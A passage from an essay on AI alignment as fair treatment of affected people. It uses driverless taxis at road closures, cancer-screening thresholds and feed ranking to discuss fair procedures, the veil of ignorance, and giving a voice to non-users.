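| Cones | A crash rate leaves out closures that the car enters without hitting anyone | Outsiders can't see how the software recognises a closure | The road worker never chose to use the taxi |
| Cancer threshold | A count of cancers found includes harmless ones | Nobody knows which of the cancers were harmless | Patients and those who pay for care may value errors differently |
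| Divisive post | Reading time makes anger look like approval | The platform has most of the data | The post insults people who may not use the app |

Fixing one of these doesn't necessarily fix the others. A platform could publish all its data and still rank posts for the benefit of advertisers. All three fields can also share the table as a framework, but only for finding problems, because it provides no way to decide whose interests should take priority.

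LaCroix predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the contrasting example because it has a narrow goal and directly affects few people. Driving fits this pattern only partly. A driverless taxi affects everyone on the road, a varied group, but nearly all of them want it to stay out of closed lanes. The difficulty of alignment depends more on how much people disagree about the particular behaviour than on how many people are affected or how varied they are.

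When people disagree, a fair procedure might still produce rules they can accept. Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, without first establishing which morality is true. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) developed this idea in *A Matter of Principle?* into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims.

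Gabriel and Keeling criticise two popular targets for alignment, the user's intentions and the formula "helpful, honest and harmless". They consider both too incomplete to guide systems that work in many fields and affect several parties. They also think both rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify a system to the people it affects. They think AI systems should follow principles that come out of fair processes. These principles can differ between settings, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also allows them to vary with the practice and local customs. The three systems could therefore share a process but follow different rules.

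Passengers might vote overwhelmingly for cars that edge through coned-off areas that look empty. Their vote wouldn't justify the risk to a road worker, who gains nothing from the shorter trip. A screening programme can give a better justification to a woman whose cancer it missed, because a lower threshold would have harmed many healthy women and she could just as easily have been one of them. The platform can justify the divisive post to its advertisers on the grounds that it kept someone reading, but that doesn't justify it to the people the post insults.

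*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested one possible process in five studies with 2,508 participants. The "veil of ignorance", an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, means choosing rules without knowing which position you will have under them. Participants behind the veil were more likely than those who knew their position to choose principles that prioritised the worst-off, and to endorse their choice on reflection. Fairness considerations explained the difference better than political views or attitudes to risk.

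Women being screened are almost behind a veil of ignorance already, since they don't know in advance whether they will have a missed cancer, a false alarm or neither. But giving priority to the worst-off could push the threshold very low. The worst-off person is usually the woman whose cancer the software misses, and a programme that considered only her would accept almost any number of biopsies on healthy women. The veil is also less helpful for the post, because people who imagine not knowing whether they will be its reader, author or target still bring their own beliefs about free speech.

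### People who never took part

Fair processes are hardest to apply to people who were never consulted. Road workers, future patients and people without social media accounts can be affected by a rule that others agreed on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' hypothetical agreement would include them in principle, but someone has to guess what they would have agreed to. A platform making that guess could easily conclude that they would have accepted its current practices.

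Common training methods don't solve this. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine crowdsourcing, training on human ratings, and training on a written set of principles in a 2025 paper summarised by MINT, a philosophy research group. They argue that when people reasonably disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives a system's controversial answers enough justification or political legitimacy. For example, a thousand paid raters can help a platform predict which posts people find insulting, but they have no authority to decide for everyone else how many such posts a feed should show.

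Li points out that inviting more people to take part puts the burden on the affected groups to explain their values, and that the outcome may depend on how well organised those groups are. Road workers often have unions and breast cancer patients have well-known charities, but the people insulted by a divisive post may have nothing else in common to organise around.

Drawing a panel by lot from the whole population, instead of from a platform's users, would give non-users a voice, but it would often miss small groups. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 100 people has about a 37% chance of including none of its members. Organisers could reserve places for groups that a rule is likely to affect, but they would have to identify those groups in advance. People also need a way to challenge a rule once it is in use. LaCroix includes this in governance, as a continuing process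 in which affected communities can contest and change decisions. California's regulator could bar Waymo from freeways to protect road workers who had never ridden in its cars. In the United States, someone without an account who objects to how a feed ranks lawful posts has no comparable authority to turn to.
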